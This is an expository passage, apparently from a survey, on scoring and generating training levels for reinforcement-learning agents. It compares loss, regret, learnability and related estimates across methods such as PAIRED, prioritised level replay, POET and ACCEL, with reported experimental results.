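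In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) also use a second network, which predicts the error that the model would have made before its latest update. They tested this learning-progress method on a simulated car in a valley, measuring how many of 100 regions of position and speed the agent visited. When there was no noise, correcting for it reduced coverage from 90.9%, with an older method based on prediction error, to 76.5%. When they added an action that produced random observations, coverage fell to 12.8% for the older method and 67.0% for theirs.

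### How much noise a level search meets

A search for levels that maximise loss is less easily misled by random noise than a curiosity-driven agent. The value function predicts returns rather than images, so screen flicker that doesn't affect rewards causes no lasting value error. Many simulators are also deterministic, so the same level and actions always produce the same result.

Determinism doesn't remove the problem, though. Imagine mazes where the goal lies behind one of two identical doors and there is only time to open one. In each maze the goal's position is fixed, but the agent can't see it. The best it can do on a new maze is predict 0.5 and succeed half the time, for a loss of 0.25. This is level B again, but with no randomness in the simulator. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* points out that partial observability, a weak learning algorithm or an inadequate model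 can cause the same trouble as true randomness. Changing the score to regret doesn't fully solve the problem either, because regret can also have a part that no training removes, as *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) notes.

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, suggest two remedies: modelling the noise explicitly, or using the mean performance over a batch of episodes. The second works only if the errors are averaged before they are squared. On the coin flip, the errors are +0.5 and −0.5. Squaring them first gives 0.25 however many episodes the agent plays, but averaging them first gives a number close to zero. On level A, the average error is −0.7. With 20 episodes per level, the standard error of these averages is about 0.1, so the two levels are easy to tell apart. The unsolvable level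 C still has the largest average error in magnitude, at −0.9, because the agent really is wrong about it.

### Reducible loss

Researchers who train image classifiers face the same choice between hard examples and noisy ones. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*, repeatedly drew a large random batch of images and trained only on the highest-scoring tenth. The scores they compared included the current loss and the reducible loss, which is the current loss minus the loss of a second model trained on separate held-out data. If an image has the wrong label, the second model can't predict that label either, so the difference is small. They ran each comparison on the original data and again after randomly changing 10% of the labels.

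| Dataset | Highest loss (%) | Random (%) | Highest reducible loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 87 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy labels | 28 | 85 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42 | 54 | 61 |
| CIFAR-100, noisy labels | 4 | 50 | 60 |
| CINIC-10 | 36 | 80 | 83 |
| CINIC-10, noisy labels | 16 | 78 | 82 |

These are final test accuracies. On the original CIFAR-10, selecting by loss did slightly better than random selection. But its accuracy fell from 90% to 28% when one label in ten was wrong, and it did badly on the other two datasets even without added noise. A small share of bad data did so much damage because the method trains on the highest-loss tenth of each batch, which can consist mostly of the wrongly labelled examples.

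*Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (Sujit, Nath and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates a milder version in reinforcement learning, using a seven-by-seven grid. The agent started in one corner and earned a reward of 2 for reaching the opposite one, while a square near the centre paid a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5. Prioritised replay kept sampling the random square and failed to solve the task with limited experience, while uniform replay did better. The average squared error on the random square can never fall below about 0.08, whereas the error on every other move eventually reaches zero.

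The alternative priority, reducible loss, is the loss under the current network minus the loss under an older copy of it. It needs no held-out data, and it outperformed prioritised replay across four groups of benchmark tasks. In a task with a running quadruped, the average error after training was 0.62 with ordinary replay, 2.24 with prioritised replay and 0.35 with reducible loss. In a task with a running cheetah, however, reducible loss left the largest error of the three.

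Both versions of reducible loss have a serious weakness as ways to find unlearned cases. If neither the current network nor its older copy has learned the trick in level A, the loss is high under both and the difference is close to zero, just as it would be if the loss came from noise. Using held-out data has the same limitation when the trick is rare, because the second model has seldom seen it either. Mindermann and colleagues count this as an advantage, since unusual examples contribute little to average test accuracy. In an experiment where 20 of 100 image classes supplied most of the data, their method chose somewhat fewer images from the rare classes than random selection did, while high-loss selection chose more. A developer looking for edge cases wants a method that favours rare examples. Training the second model on a set with plenty of rare levels would help, but the developer would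 first have to know which levels those are.

### Failures that the agent expects

Neither learning progress nor reducible loss selects level D, because it has no error to reduce. The strongest defence of loss is that a curriculum should skip D for now, an argument Jiang calls the Value Correction Hypothesis. It applies where rewards are sparse, so that the agent gets nothing until it succeeds. The agent always fails on levels far beyond its ability, and its value function soon learns to predict this. Its predictions keep being wrong on levels at the edge of its ability, because its results there change as it improves. High loss therefore leads the agent to levels where it is making progress, and what it learns there may bring some of the levels it always failed to the edge of its ability.

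An agent could learn to walk away from the goal to get round a long wall by first training on mazes with shorter walls. If the wall is only two cells long, the agent will sometimes get round it by accident. That success raises the loss, so the agent trains on more such mazes and becomes able to learn ones with four-cell walls. This works only if the simulator can produce easier versions of the problem. If a door opens only after the agent steps on four tiles in the right order, and the simulator can't produce a door that needs fewer, no intermediate level exists and the loss on the hard level stays at zero.

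Experiments with Prioritized Level Replay support using the hypothesis to choose training levels. Jiang trained agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, with ten runs per game. Compared with uniform sampling, choosing levels by value error significantly improved the return on unseen levels in ten games and significantly reduced the generalisation gap in seven. A method based on learning progress, measured as the trend in recent returns, significantly reduced the gap in only two. So learning progress isn't automatically better, even though it handles noise better in principle.

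Two features of these experiments limit how far their results apply to an evolutionary generator. The algorithm chose among levels from an ordinary random generator, which rarely produces extreme cases, whereas evolution builds them. It also gave some of the training to levels that the agent had not played for a long time, regardless of their scores, and the gains occurred only when it used both score and time since last play. Revisiting old levels can reveal that the agent can now solve one it could not solve before, and a generator that selects purely by loss would not revisit them.

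### Whether training on the level helps

Even when high loss reveals a missing skill, the agent may not learn it by playing the level. With a success rate of 0.2, as on A, 100 episodes contain about 20 successes to learn from. If the success rate were one in 10,000, 100 episodes would almost certainly contain none, and A would look exactly like the unsolvable level C. The agent would learn to expect failure there, so its loss would fall while it kept failing, as on D. Training on unsolved levels can also harm performance elsewhere, as it did for Song and Schneider's walker, which did worse when it trained on randomly chosen failures.

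Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette propose three requirements for a useful training level: the agent can still improve on it, the agent can learn to do so efficiently, and the level's solution doesn't conflict with the solutions of other levels. The two-door mazes violate the third requirement. If the agent always opens the left door, a generator can raise the loss by putting every goal on the right. The agent then learns to go right, the generator moves the goals to the left, and this can continue indefinitely without the agent getting better at the game.

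*PACE* (2026), short for "parameter change", argues for a score that directly reflects the agent's learning progress. The most direct test would be to train a copy of the agent on the level and see whether its success rate rises, both there and on similar levels. This would distinguish A from the others, because correcting a prediction on C lowers the loss but not the failure rate. The test takes too much compute to run on every candidate in an evolutionary search, but not on a few dozen finalists.

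### Conditions for relying on high loss

High loss is good evidence of an unlearned case under the following conditions:

- A planner, a person or another agent has solved the level.
- The loss comes from repeated episodes with the actual agent, not only from a surrogate.
- The agent's average prediction is still wrong after the noise in individual outcomes has cancelled out.
- Rewards are of similar size across the levels under comparison.
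- The agent's return is well below what the solver achieved with the same observations.

Requiring the same observations excludes cases like the two doors, where a planner with a full map would always succeed but the agent doesn't observe enough to do the same.

Once a developer has compared the agent with a solver, the agent's low return shows that it has failed, whatever its loss. Loss is therefore useful mainly as a quick way to choose which levels to compare. If a search produces 500 candidates, playing each one 20 times takes 10,000 episodes, but playing only the 25 with the highest loss takes 500.

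The filter can miss levels that the agent hasn't learned, because loss can be low either when the agent has mastered a level or when it has stopped attempting it. A developer who wants to find failures like D therefore also has to check success rates on levels that the search rejected.

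## Low return, regret and learnability as alternatives to loss

Loss can miss levels that the agent always fails. Researchers have also tried scores based on the agent's results instead of its prediction errors. The main ones are:

- Low return: the agent's expected return with the sign reversed, so that the worst results get the highest score.
- Regret: the best achievable expected return on the level minus the agent's.
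- Learnability: p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level.

The table applies them to levels A to D, whose losses were 0.65, 0.25, 0.81 and 0.

| Level | Return | Best possible return | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unlearned trick | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| B: coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C: unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: expected failure | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

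A search for low return can't distinguish C from D. In practice it will mostly find levels like C, because a few blocks can wall off a goal, while a maze that is hard but solvable needs many blocks in the right places. Dennis and colleagues trained a generator to minimise an agent's return, and it built mazes with unreachable goals. In another experiment, their generator applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. They raised the limit on these forces over 300 iterations, and once the limit reached its maximum, the robot's reward fell to zero for the rest of training.

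Regret is the only score that ranks D first and gives B and C zero. But calculating it requires the best possible return on each level, which a developer rarely knows. Regret also doesn't measure whether the agent can learn from a level, so D keeps its high regret and takes up training time even if the agent succeeds there too rarely to learn.

In the mazes with two identical doors, the agent's average regret stays at 0.5 no matter how long the agent trains. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* calls this problem regret stagnation.

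Computing learnability requires only the agent's success rate, which about 20 episodes are enough to estimate roughly. Learnability peaks at 0.25 for levels the agent solves half the time and falls to 0.09 at success rates of 10% and 90%. It rightly gives no weight to C, but it ranks the coin flip above A and scores D at zero, the same as an unsolvable level.

### Minimax regret

A generator that maximises regret and an agent that minimises it play a game. The agent's best strategy is the minimax regret policy, whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the minimax regret rule in 1951 for decisions where the probabilities are unknown.

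Dennis and colleagues compare minimax regret with the alternatives in two small examples. In the first, one policy scores 0 on both of two levels, and another scores 100 on the first level and −1 on the second. The first policy is better by lowest return, because 0 is more than −1. But its regret on the first level is 100, while the second policy's regret is at most 1 on either level, so minimax regret chooses the second policy.

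The other example has five levels, and any score of 75 or more counts as success. One policy scores 75 on every level. Five others each score 0 on a different level and 100 on the other four. Domain randomisation favours these five because they average 80. Minimax regret chooses the policy that always succeeds, because its regret is 25 on every level, while each of the others has a regret of 100 on the level it fails.

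They prove a general version of this result. Minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds on every solvable level, provided that:

- A single policy exists that succeeds wherever success is possible.
- The gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the differences among successes, and larger than the differences among failures.

The policy that always succeeds has regret smaller than the gap on every level, while any policy that fails a solvable level has regret at least as large as the gap there. The minimax regret policy must therefore always succeed too. The first condition is harder to meet, and it does not hold in the two-door mazes, where no single policy opens the right door every time.

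### Estimating regret with a second agent

The usual obstacle is the best achievable return. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), replaces it with the return of a second agent. The protagonist is the agent that the developer wants to train. The antagonist learns on the same levels, and the generator is a third neural network, which places the start, the goal and up to 50 blocks in a maze. Both agents play each level several times, and the estimated regret is

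best return of the antagonist − average return of the protagonist

The generator receives this number as its reward. An unsolvable maze gives it a reward of 0, because both agents score 0. If faster solutions get a higher return, the generator's reward is highest for the easiest maze that the protagonist fails, since the antagonist scores most there. As the protagonist improves, easy mazes no longer produce a reward, so the generator has to build harder ones.

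In tests on unfamiliar mazes, with five training runs per method, PAIRED's protagonist solved a labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a large maze in 18%. Agents trained against a low-return generator solved the labyrinth in 10% of attempts and never solved the large maze, while agents trained with domain randomisation solved neither.

One weakness of the estimate is that it compares one agent's best result with the other's average, so luck counts as regret. Suppose both agents play the coin flip five times. The antagonist has a 97% chance of winning at least once, and the protagonist averages 0.5, so the expected estimate is about 0.47 even though the level's true regret is zero. This didn't matter much in the maze experiment, where the levels are deterministic and only the agents' actions can be random.

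The other weakness is that the estimate in D is 0 unless the antagonist can solve the level. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the antagonist may get no learning signal, which makes the estimate poor. Training the antagonist for longer improves the estimate but leaves less computation for trying other levels.

### What the guarantee requires

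PAIRED's theoretical guarantee applies at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist's policy at such an equilibrium is a minimax regret policy if the generator and antagonist are also playing their best joint response to it.

Level D shows why the second condition matters. Suppose neither agent can solve D. The estimated regret on D is then zero, so the generator gains nothing by producing it, and since D never comes up, the antagonist gains nothing by learning to solve it. Neither can improve alone, so this can be an equilibrium even though the protagonist's true regret on D is 1. Without the joint condition, the theorem guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which means little if the antagonist is weak.

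Training may also never reach an equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues tried PAIRED on a car-racing simulator in 2021, and the generator learned to exploit whatever the antagonist did better than the protagonist. The tracks became simpler over time. The protagonist ended up driving badly even on easy tracks, and worse than an agent trained with domain randomisation.

In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues argue that PAIRED is in fact unlikely to reach equilibrium. Its generator and agents are all neural networks, and there is no general theory of when two networks trained against each other will settle down. They therefore replace the generator with something simpler. The algorithm keeps a fixed set of levels, and the adversary only chooses the probability yᵢ of training on each level i. If sᵢ is the regret on that level, the adversary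 maximises

Σ yᵢsᵢ + αH(y), where H(y) = −Σ yᵢ log yᵢ

and the agent minimises the same quantity. The entropy H(y) is largest when all levels are equally likely, so the second term stops the adversary from putting all the probability on one level. For a given agent, the best choice makes yᵢ proportional to exp(sᵢ/α). With α = 0.2, levels A to D would get 27%, 0.5%, 0.5% and 72% of the training.

Because the adversary's problem now has a single optimum, it can keep up with the agent if it learns much faster. Monette and colleagues use this to prove that training reaches, in a bounded number of steps, a policy where small changes to the weights barely reduce the worst-case objective. This is the first convergence guarantee in the field, but it promises less than it may appear to:

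- The policy is only a local solution, and may be far from the minimax regret policy.
- The guarantee covers the best policy that appears during training, which need not be the last one.
- The set of levels must be finite and fixed, so the proof doesn't cover a generator that keeps producing new ones.
- The score must be regret or low return. Learnability doesn't qualify, because an agent that maximises its return isn't thereby minimising learnability.

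The proof also assumes a smooth network and a simple training rule. In most experiments, the researchers relax these conditions and often swap new levels into the set, because this works better.

### Prioritised level replay

Most later methods estimate a level's score from the agent's own episodes, without an antagonist, and store high-scoring levels in a level buffer. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced the standard version.

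1. At the start of an episode, the algorithm decides at random whether to sample a new level or replay one from the buffer.
2. The agent plays the level and trains on the episode.
3. The algorithm scores the level from that episode and updates its place in the buffer.

It chooses levels for replay with the probability

P(i) = (1 − ρ) P_S(i) + ρ P_C(i)

P_S is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where the level with the highest score has rank 1. P_C is proportional to the number of episodes since the agent last played the level, because scores become outdated as the agent learns. In the Procgen experiments, both β and ρ were 0.1. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, so the second-ranked level gets 1/1,024 of the weight of the first. With ρ = 0.1, 90% of replays are drawn from P_S, and almost all of these go to the top level until a new episode lowers its score below another level's. Later experiments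 often use β = 1. With 4,000 levels in the buffer, the top one then gets about 11% of the score-based replays.

With its original score, based on value errors, the algorithm produced a curriculum on one MiniGrid task that moved gradually from easy to hard levels, without information about their difficulty. An agent trained on 6,000 levels eventually did better on new levels than one that sampled uniformly from all four billion levels, though the comparison used only three training runs.

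When Jiang and colleagues revised the algorithm in 2021, they wanted it to have PAIRED's guarantee, so they used a score based on regret and stopped updating the agent's weights on new random levels. They prove that, at equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret exceeds the minimum by at most twice the range of possible returns, multiplied by the share of training on random levels. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and half the training is random, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1 anyway. With no training on random levels, the bound is zero. As with PAIRED, they do not prove that training reaches the equilibrium.

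### Two estimates of regret

The 2021 paper proposed two ways to estimate regret from the agent's own episodes. The first is positive value loss:

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(Aₜ, 0), where Aₜ = Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ

T is the length of the episode and δₖ is the temporal-difference error at step k. The advantage Aₜ is a weighted sum of the errors from step t onwards. Later errors get smaller weights, and λ sets how quickly the weights shrink. A positive advantage means the episode went better than the agent predicted, and the formula replaces every negative advantage with zero.

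The second estimate, maximum Monte Carlo, uses the highest return R_max that the agent has ever achieved on the level:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ))

It approximates regret by using the agent's best past result in place of the best possible one, and the agent's prediction in place of its actual performance.

Levels A to D show how much these scores can differ from regret. Suppose again that the agent makes one prediction v at the start of an episode. The advantage is 1 − v if the agent succeeds and −v if it fails. Positive value loss discards the negative advantage, so its expected score is p(1 − v). Maximum Monte Carlo gives 1 − v if the agent has ever solved the level and −v if it hasn't. The last two columns show the scores once the agent's predictions become accurate.

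| Level | Regret | PVL | MaxMC | PVL, accurate predictions | MaxMC, accurate predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unlearned trick | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| B: coin flip | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C: unsolvable | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| D: expected failure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores are very low for A while the agent is overconfident. The agent expects to succeed there and usually fails, so a search for unlearned cases should pick A up. But positive value loss counts just the few successes, which are only slightly better than the agent expected. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* makes the same objection, noting that challenging levels tend to be harder than the agent expects and so produce negative advantages.

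With accurate predictions, positive value loss becomes p(1 − p), which is learnability. Maximum Monte Carlo becomes 1 − p on any level the agent has solved at least once, which is the true regret if a perfect policy would always succeed. So the problems with these scores come largely from wrong predictions, which can also raise the scores of easy levels. If an agent always solves a level but predicts a return of 0.6, both scores are 0.4 even though the regret is 0.

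Which estimate works better probably depends on the environment. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), which trains agents on combinations of levels and tasks, got significantly better results with maximum Monte Carlo. *TRACED* (2025) keeps positive value loss but adds the error of a model that predicts what will happen next in the environment. This gives a tighter bound on the distance from true regret if the added term has the right weight, but a developer would have to estimate the constants that determine that weight. The prediction error can also be high on levels that are merely noisy.

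### What the estimates select

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested whether estimates of regret can be used to find useful levels. They built JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot has to reach a goal without hitting a wall. The robot senses distances with a simulated laser scanner and never sees the whole 11-by-11-metre map.

They took the best of several agents trained with prioritised level replay and maximum Monte Carlo, and ran it on random levels. They collected 2,500 of these levels, divided evenly between ten ranges of success rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the agent on each level again, in ten parallel copies of 512 steps each, and compared the scores with its success rate.

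Maximum Monte Carlo had no correlation with learnability and a slight positive correlation with success rate. On a solvable level where only success counts, regret falls as the success rate rises, so the score, if anything, tended to be higher where regret was lower. Positive value loss had a weak correlation with learnability, but it varied so much that many mastered levels scored as high as levels the agent solved half the time. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent's value predictions cause these problems, since returns are hard to predict from a partial view of the map.

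This analysis used one agent in one environment, so by itself it might not mean much. But the paper also reports what the level buffers contained during training, averaged over three runs. In the table, ACCEL is the method that mutates high-scoring levels, and the last two rows come from the paper's own method, Sampling for Learnability.

| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
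| Prioritised level replay, PVL | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Prioritised level replay, MaxMC | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| ACCEL, PVL | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Random levels | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Selected for learnability | 0.22 | 0.59 |

The agents had already mastered most of the levels in the buffers, which were meant to hold levels that exposed their weaknesses. Their success rates were higher on these levels than on random ones, partly because some random levels are unsolvable. In the ACCEL rows, which are the most relevant to an evolutionary generator, the agent solved the levels produced by selection and mutation at least 94% of the time.

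### Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues' alternative measures success rates directly. By default, it repeats the following steps:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels and run the current agent on each for 2,000 steps, without training.
2. Calculate p(1 − p) for each level and keep the 1,000 highest.
3. Train the agent for 50 updates, with half of the levels from this set and half random. Then discard the set and start again.

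In JaxNav they kept 100 levels and trained only on those. They justify the formula p(1 − p) as the chance of a success to learn from, p, multiplied by the room left for improvement, 1 − p.

The extra episodes added little training time in JaxNav, where a run took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for prioritised level replay. The increase was small because a graphics processor can simulate thousands of levels at once and the measuring episodes require no weight updates. In a slower simulator, these episodes could easily take up most of the training time.

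They also tested variants of the formula. One gave the same score to every level that the agent solved sometimes but not always. It did worse than p(1 − p) but still beat the existing methods in JaxNav, so much of the benefit may come from leaving out levels the agent always or never solves. Moving the score's peak to a success rate of 0.99 gave poor results, which fits with the failure of buffers full of mastered levels.

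### Performance on each agent's worst levels

Researchers had usually compared these methods on a handful of hand-designed levels. Rutherford and colleagues wanted to measure robustness, so they borrowed conditional value at risk from finance, where it means the average outcome in the worst α% of cases. Their version works like this:

1. Sample 10,000 random levels and keep the sample to solvable ones.
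2. Run the trained agent for ten episodes on each.
3. Take the α% of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. Run the agent again on those levels and report its average success rate.

The second run corrects for bad luck in the first, just as replaying the highest-scoring levels does in a search for high loss. Without the second run, an agent with a true success rate of 90% on every level would appear to solve its worst 1% of levels only about 60% of the time.

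In JaxNav, with ten training runs per method, all methods had similar success rates over the full 10,000 levels. On the worst levels, Sampling for Learnability did better than domain randomisation, prioritised level replay and ACCEL over a wide range of α. The results were the same in MiniGrid, where most methods had looked equally good on the hand-designed mazes. Sampling for Learnability also beat prioritised level replay and domain randomisation on XLand-MiniGrid, a set of grid tasks with varying rules, with five runs each.

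Performance on the worst levels improved even though learnability gives no weight to a level that the agent never solves. Practice on levels that the agent solves about half the time seems to have carried over to harder ones, as the Value Correction Hypothesis predicts. However, the test is less informative about rare cases, because a sample of 10,000 levels will usually miss a type that occurs once in 100,000.

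Rutherford and colleagues also tested a method in JaxNav that scored levels by 1 − p and sampled only solvable ones. This is close to true regret, and it matched Sampling for Learnability. When they allowed unsolvable levels, the same score did badly because it then behaves like low return. The experiment is therefore evidence against the estimates of regret, not regret itself. It also suggests that a solvability check may help a developer more than a more sophisticated score.

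### Results since 2024

Rutherford and colleagues' method works only in deterministic environments where each episode ends in success or failure. Monette and colleagues extended learnability to other kinds of return by using the standard deviation of the agent's returns on a level. In several environments, the standard deviation alone gave high scores to levels where the agent did very badly. They therefore multiplied it by a bell curve centred on the average return across the buffer, which favours levels of middling difficulty. In Craftax, a survival game with many kinds of reward, methods using this combined score outperformed prioritised level replay using the maximum Monte Carlo score.

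In MiniGrid, a program can calculate the best achievable return in each maze, so they could use true regret as the score. With this score, their adversary clearly beat every other method, including Sampling for Learnability, on the worst levels. The score doesn't fully explain this result, because prioritised level replay did no better with true regret than with maximum Monte Carlo. In XLand-MiniGrid, where nobody can calculate true regret, their method did best with learnability as the score.

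*PACE* takes a different approach and scores a level by how much one training update on it changes the policy's weights:

S = ‖θ_new − θ_old‖² / α

Here θ stands for the weights and α for the step size. A single small update along the gradient of the return improves the return on that level by approximately S. In MiniGrid, the average over the middle half of the test results was 0.964, compared with 0.808 for the best earlier method in the comparison.

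This score doesn't require comparing value predictions with returns, but it probably still has trouble with levels B and D. On B, the result of each coin flip pushes the weights in some direction, so a single update can move them a long way even though the pushes cancel out over many episodes. On D, an agent that always fails and expects to fail gets almost no update, so the level scores close to zero.

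## What evolutionary search can reach

A score can only help if the search finds levels that deserve a high one. Building on levels it has already found gives an evolutionary generator an advantage over random sampling under three conditions:

- Small edits change the fitness by small amounts, so levels close to a good level tend to be good as well.
- A chain of edits leads to the hard levels, and every level along the way scores well enough to survive selection.
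- Scoring a level takes so little computation that the search can try many.

### A door that seldom matters

In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues describe a maze that violates the first condition. It contains a key and a locked door. In most random layouts the agent can walk round the door, so the door acts as a wall and the key is useless. The agent needs the key only when the door blocks the sole route to the goal.

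Suppose the door lies in a row of 13 cells between the start and the goal, and the agent can find its way round walls but has not learned to use keys. As long as one of the other 12 cells is open, the agent gets through and its regret is close to zero. Once all 12 are walls, it fails and its regret is close to 1. The first 11 walls therefore don't raise the regret, except perhaps by making the route longer. A further edit could also return the regret to zero by making the level unsolvable, for example by walling in the key.

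Random sampling is also unlikely to produce a level like this. If half of all cells are walls, the other 12 cells in the door's row are all walls in one level out of 4,096. In a grid 21 cells across, the chance is about one in a million. Crooked walls can also block the way, so the true odds are better, but they still get worse as the grid grows.

The second condition can fail when a change takes two edits and the level in between is worse. For example, a maze might have a wall whose only gap is at the left end, and be harder if the gap were at the right end. Closing the left gap first makes the maze unsolvable, while opening the right gap first leaves two gaps and makes the maze easier. Either edit alone lowers the regret, so a strict search would reject it. Making several edits at once avoids this problem, but each new level then resembles its parent less, so the parent's score is a less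 reliable guide to the new level's score.

### POET

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, evolved obstacle courses for a two-legged walker, with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. POET keeps up to 20 terrains at a time and pairs each with its own agent. It begins with a single flat terrain and then does the following:

1. At intervals, it mutates terrains whose agents have a return of at least 200. A mutation changes settings such as the width of the gaps by a fixed amount.
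2. It runs the parent's agent on each new terrain and discards the terrain unless the return is between 50 and 300. A lower return suggests that the terrain is too hard for now, and a higher one that it is trivial.
3. It trains each agent on its own terrain.
4. At intervals, it tests the agents on each other's terrains. If another agent does better on a terrain than the one paired with it, POET replaces the paired agent with a copy of the better one.

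The limits of 50 and 300 work because the walker earns reward for all the ground it covers. Making a gap slightly wider usually lowers the return slightly, so many mutations stay within the limits. In the maze with the locked door, one edit would take the return from nearly 1 to 0, so a similar filter would discard the first level that needed the key.

Wang and colleagues call a terrain extremely challenging if its maximum stump height is at least 2.4 units, its maximum gap width is at least 6 units and its roughness is at least 4.5. A standard benchmark course for the same walker has values of 2, 3 and 1. In POET, the maximum gap width starts at 0.8 units and grows by 0.4 per mutation, so reaching 6 takes at least 13 further mutations. POET created and solved extremely challenging terrains in all three runs, but each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

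To find out whether the intermediate terrains were necessary, the researchers trained new agents directly on five terrains POET had solved. Success required a return of 230. The best return from five attempts on each terrain ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, because the agents learned to stop in front of an obstacle instead of risking the penalty of 100 for a fall. The researchers also tried a conventional curriculum that gradually made a flat course more like a chosen POET terrain, with the same number of training steps as POET. It often succeeded when the terrain met only one of the three thresholds, but fell well short on harder terrains.

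POET needed to exchange agents between terrains to solve extremely challenging ones. In three runs without any exchange, it solved none of them. In one case, an agent had learned to cross flat ground without standing up fully. A copy of it, placed on a terrain with small stumps, eventually learned to stand and jump over them. POET then moved this copy back to the flat terrain, where its return reached 349, while the original, still crouching, reached only 309 with the same amount of training. POET tested nearly 19,000 possible replacements in each run, and about half were better than the agent already on the terrain. A sequence of suitable levels may therefore not be enough if the agent acquires a bad habit early on.

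### ACCEL

ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, trains a single agent and replaces POET's return limits with estimated regret. It combines level replay with mutation:

1. It fills a level buffer with simple levels, such as empty rooms.
2. It replays a high-scoring level from the buffer and trains the agent on it.
3. It makes a few random edits to that level, such as adding or removing blocks.
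4. It runs the agent on the edited level without training, and adds the level to the buffer if its estimated regret is high enough.

Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, who developed ACCEL, say their key assumption is the smoothness condition that levels a few edits apart have similar regret. Scoring takes a modest amount of computation. In their maze experiments, ACCEL used 369 million simulation steps, compared with 327 million for prioritised level replay.

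Small edits added up to hard mazes. The researchers followed one maze through 63 generations and tested agents from four stages of training on it. All four could solve the version from generation 27, but only the two with the most training still achieved a high return on the version from generation 63.

The agents were trained on mazes 15 cells across. In mazes 51 cells across, ACCEL's agents succeeded in 53% of attempts and those trained with prioritised level replay in 25%, averaged over five training runs each. Agents trained with the other methods failed. In mazes 101 cells across, success rates fell to 8% for ACCEL and 4% for prioritised level replay. The successful agents in the 51-cell mazes roughly followed the left-hand wall, which works in any maze whose walls are all connected. Their success is impressive, but it shows that they learned a widely useful rule, not that they mastered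 many rare cases.

The researchers also tested ACCEL on the walker, with ten training runs per method. ALP-GMM, one of the methods they compared, favours terrain settings where the agent's return is changing quickly. The table gives the percentage of test episodes solved.

| Test terrain | Prioritised level replay | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4 | 7 | 44 |
| Gaps | 20 | 58 | 61 |
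| Rough ground | 23 | 13 | 73 |
| Stairs (never in training) | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Standard benchmark course | 21 | 20 | 65 |
| Extremely challenging | 1 | 2 | 12 |

Random sampling easily finds hard terrain here. If stump height, gap width and roughness are each drawn uniformly between zero and their maximum, about one terrain in nine meets all three of POET's thresholds. The walker therefore has the opposite problem from the maze with the key. Hard levels are common, but levels the agent can learn from are rare.

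This may explain why ACCEL's simple starting levels mattered more for the walker than for the mazes. In an experiment with more terrain settings, prioritised level replay had an average return of 103 on the test terrains. Adding edits to randomly sampled terrains raised it to 141, and starting from easy terrains instead raised it to 203. ACCEL solved 88% of hand-designed test mazes when it started from random layouts and 90% when it started from empty rooms.

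### Does the editing help?

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested this in mazes by replacing each batch of edited levels with the same number of new random ones. After 10,000 updates, agents trained with editing solved 79% of the hand-designed mazes, compared with 58% for those trained without it. The standard errors over five runs were 4 and 5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A third version used reinforcement learning to train an editor to maximise the estimated regret. Its agents solved 74% of the mazes, so maximising the estimate more aggressively brought no benefit.

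The experiment doesn't show whether editing helps because it finds levels with higher regret. Rutherford and colleagues found that ACCEL's buffers in their robot simulator contained mostly levels that the agent had already mastered. Editing such levels could still be useful. The ACCEL researchers suggest that edits can show the agent the same problem in different surroundings, by leaving the solution unchanged, or force it to explore, by closing a corridor. Testing a version that edits randomly chosen levels would show how much the score contributes. The tower-defence experiment lacked this control too.

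A drawback of editing is that most of the buffer can descend from a few successful levels. In a small grid with lava, the researchers compared two setups. One had a buffer of 4,000 levels and no new random levels, while the other had a buffer of 10,000 and used random levels for 10% of new episodes. With the smaller buffer, descendants of ten ancestors made up a much larger share of the highest-ranked levels, and the agent did worse on test levels.

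### The comparison with POET

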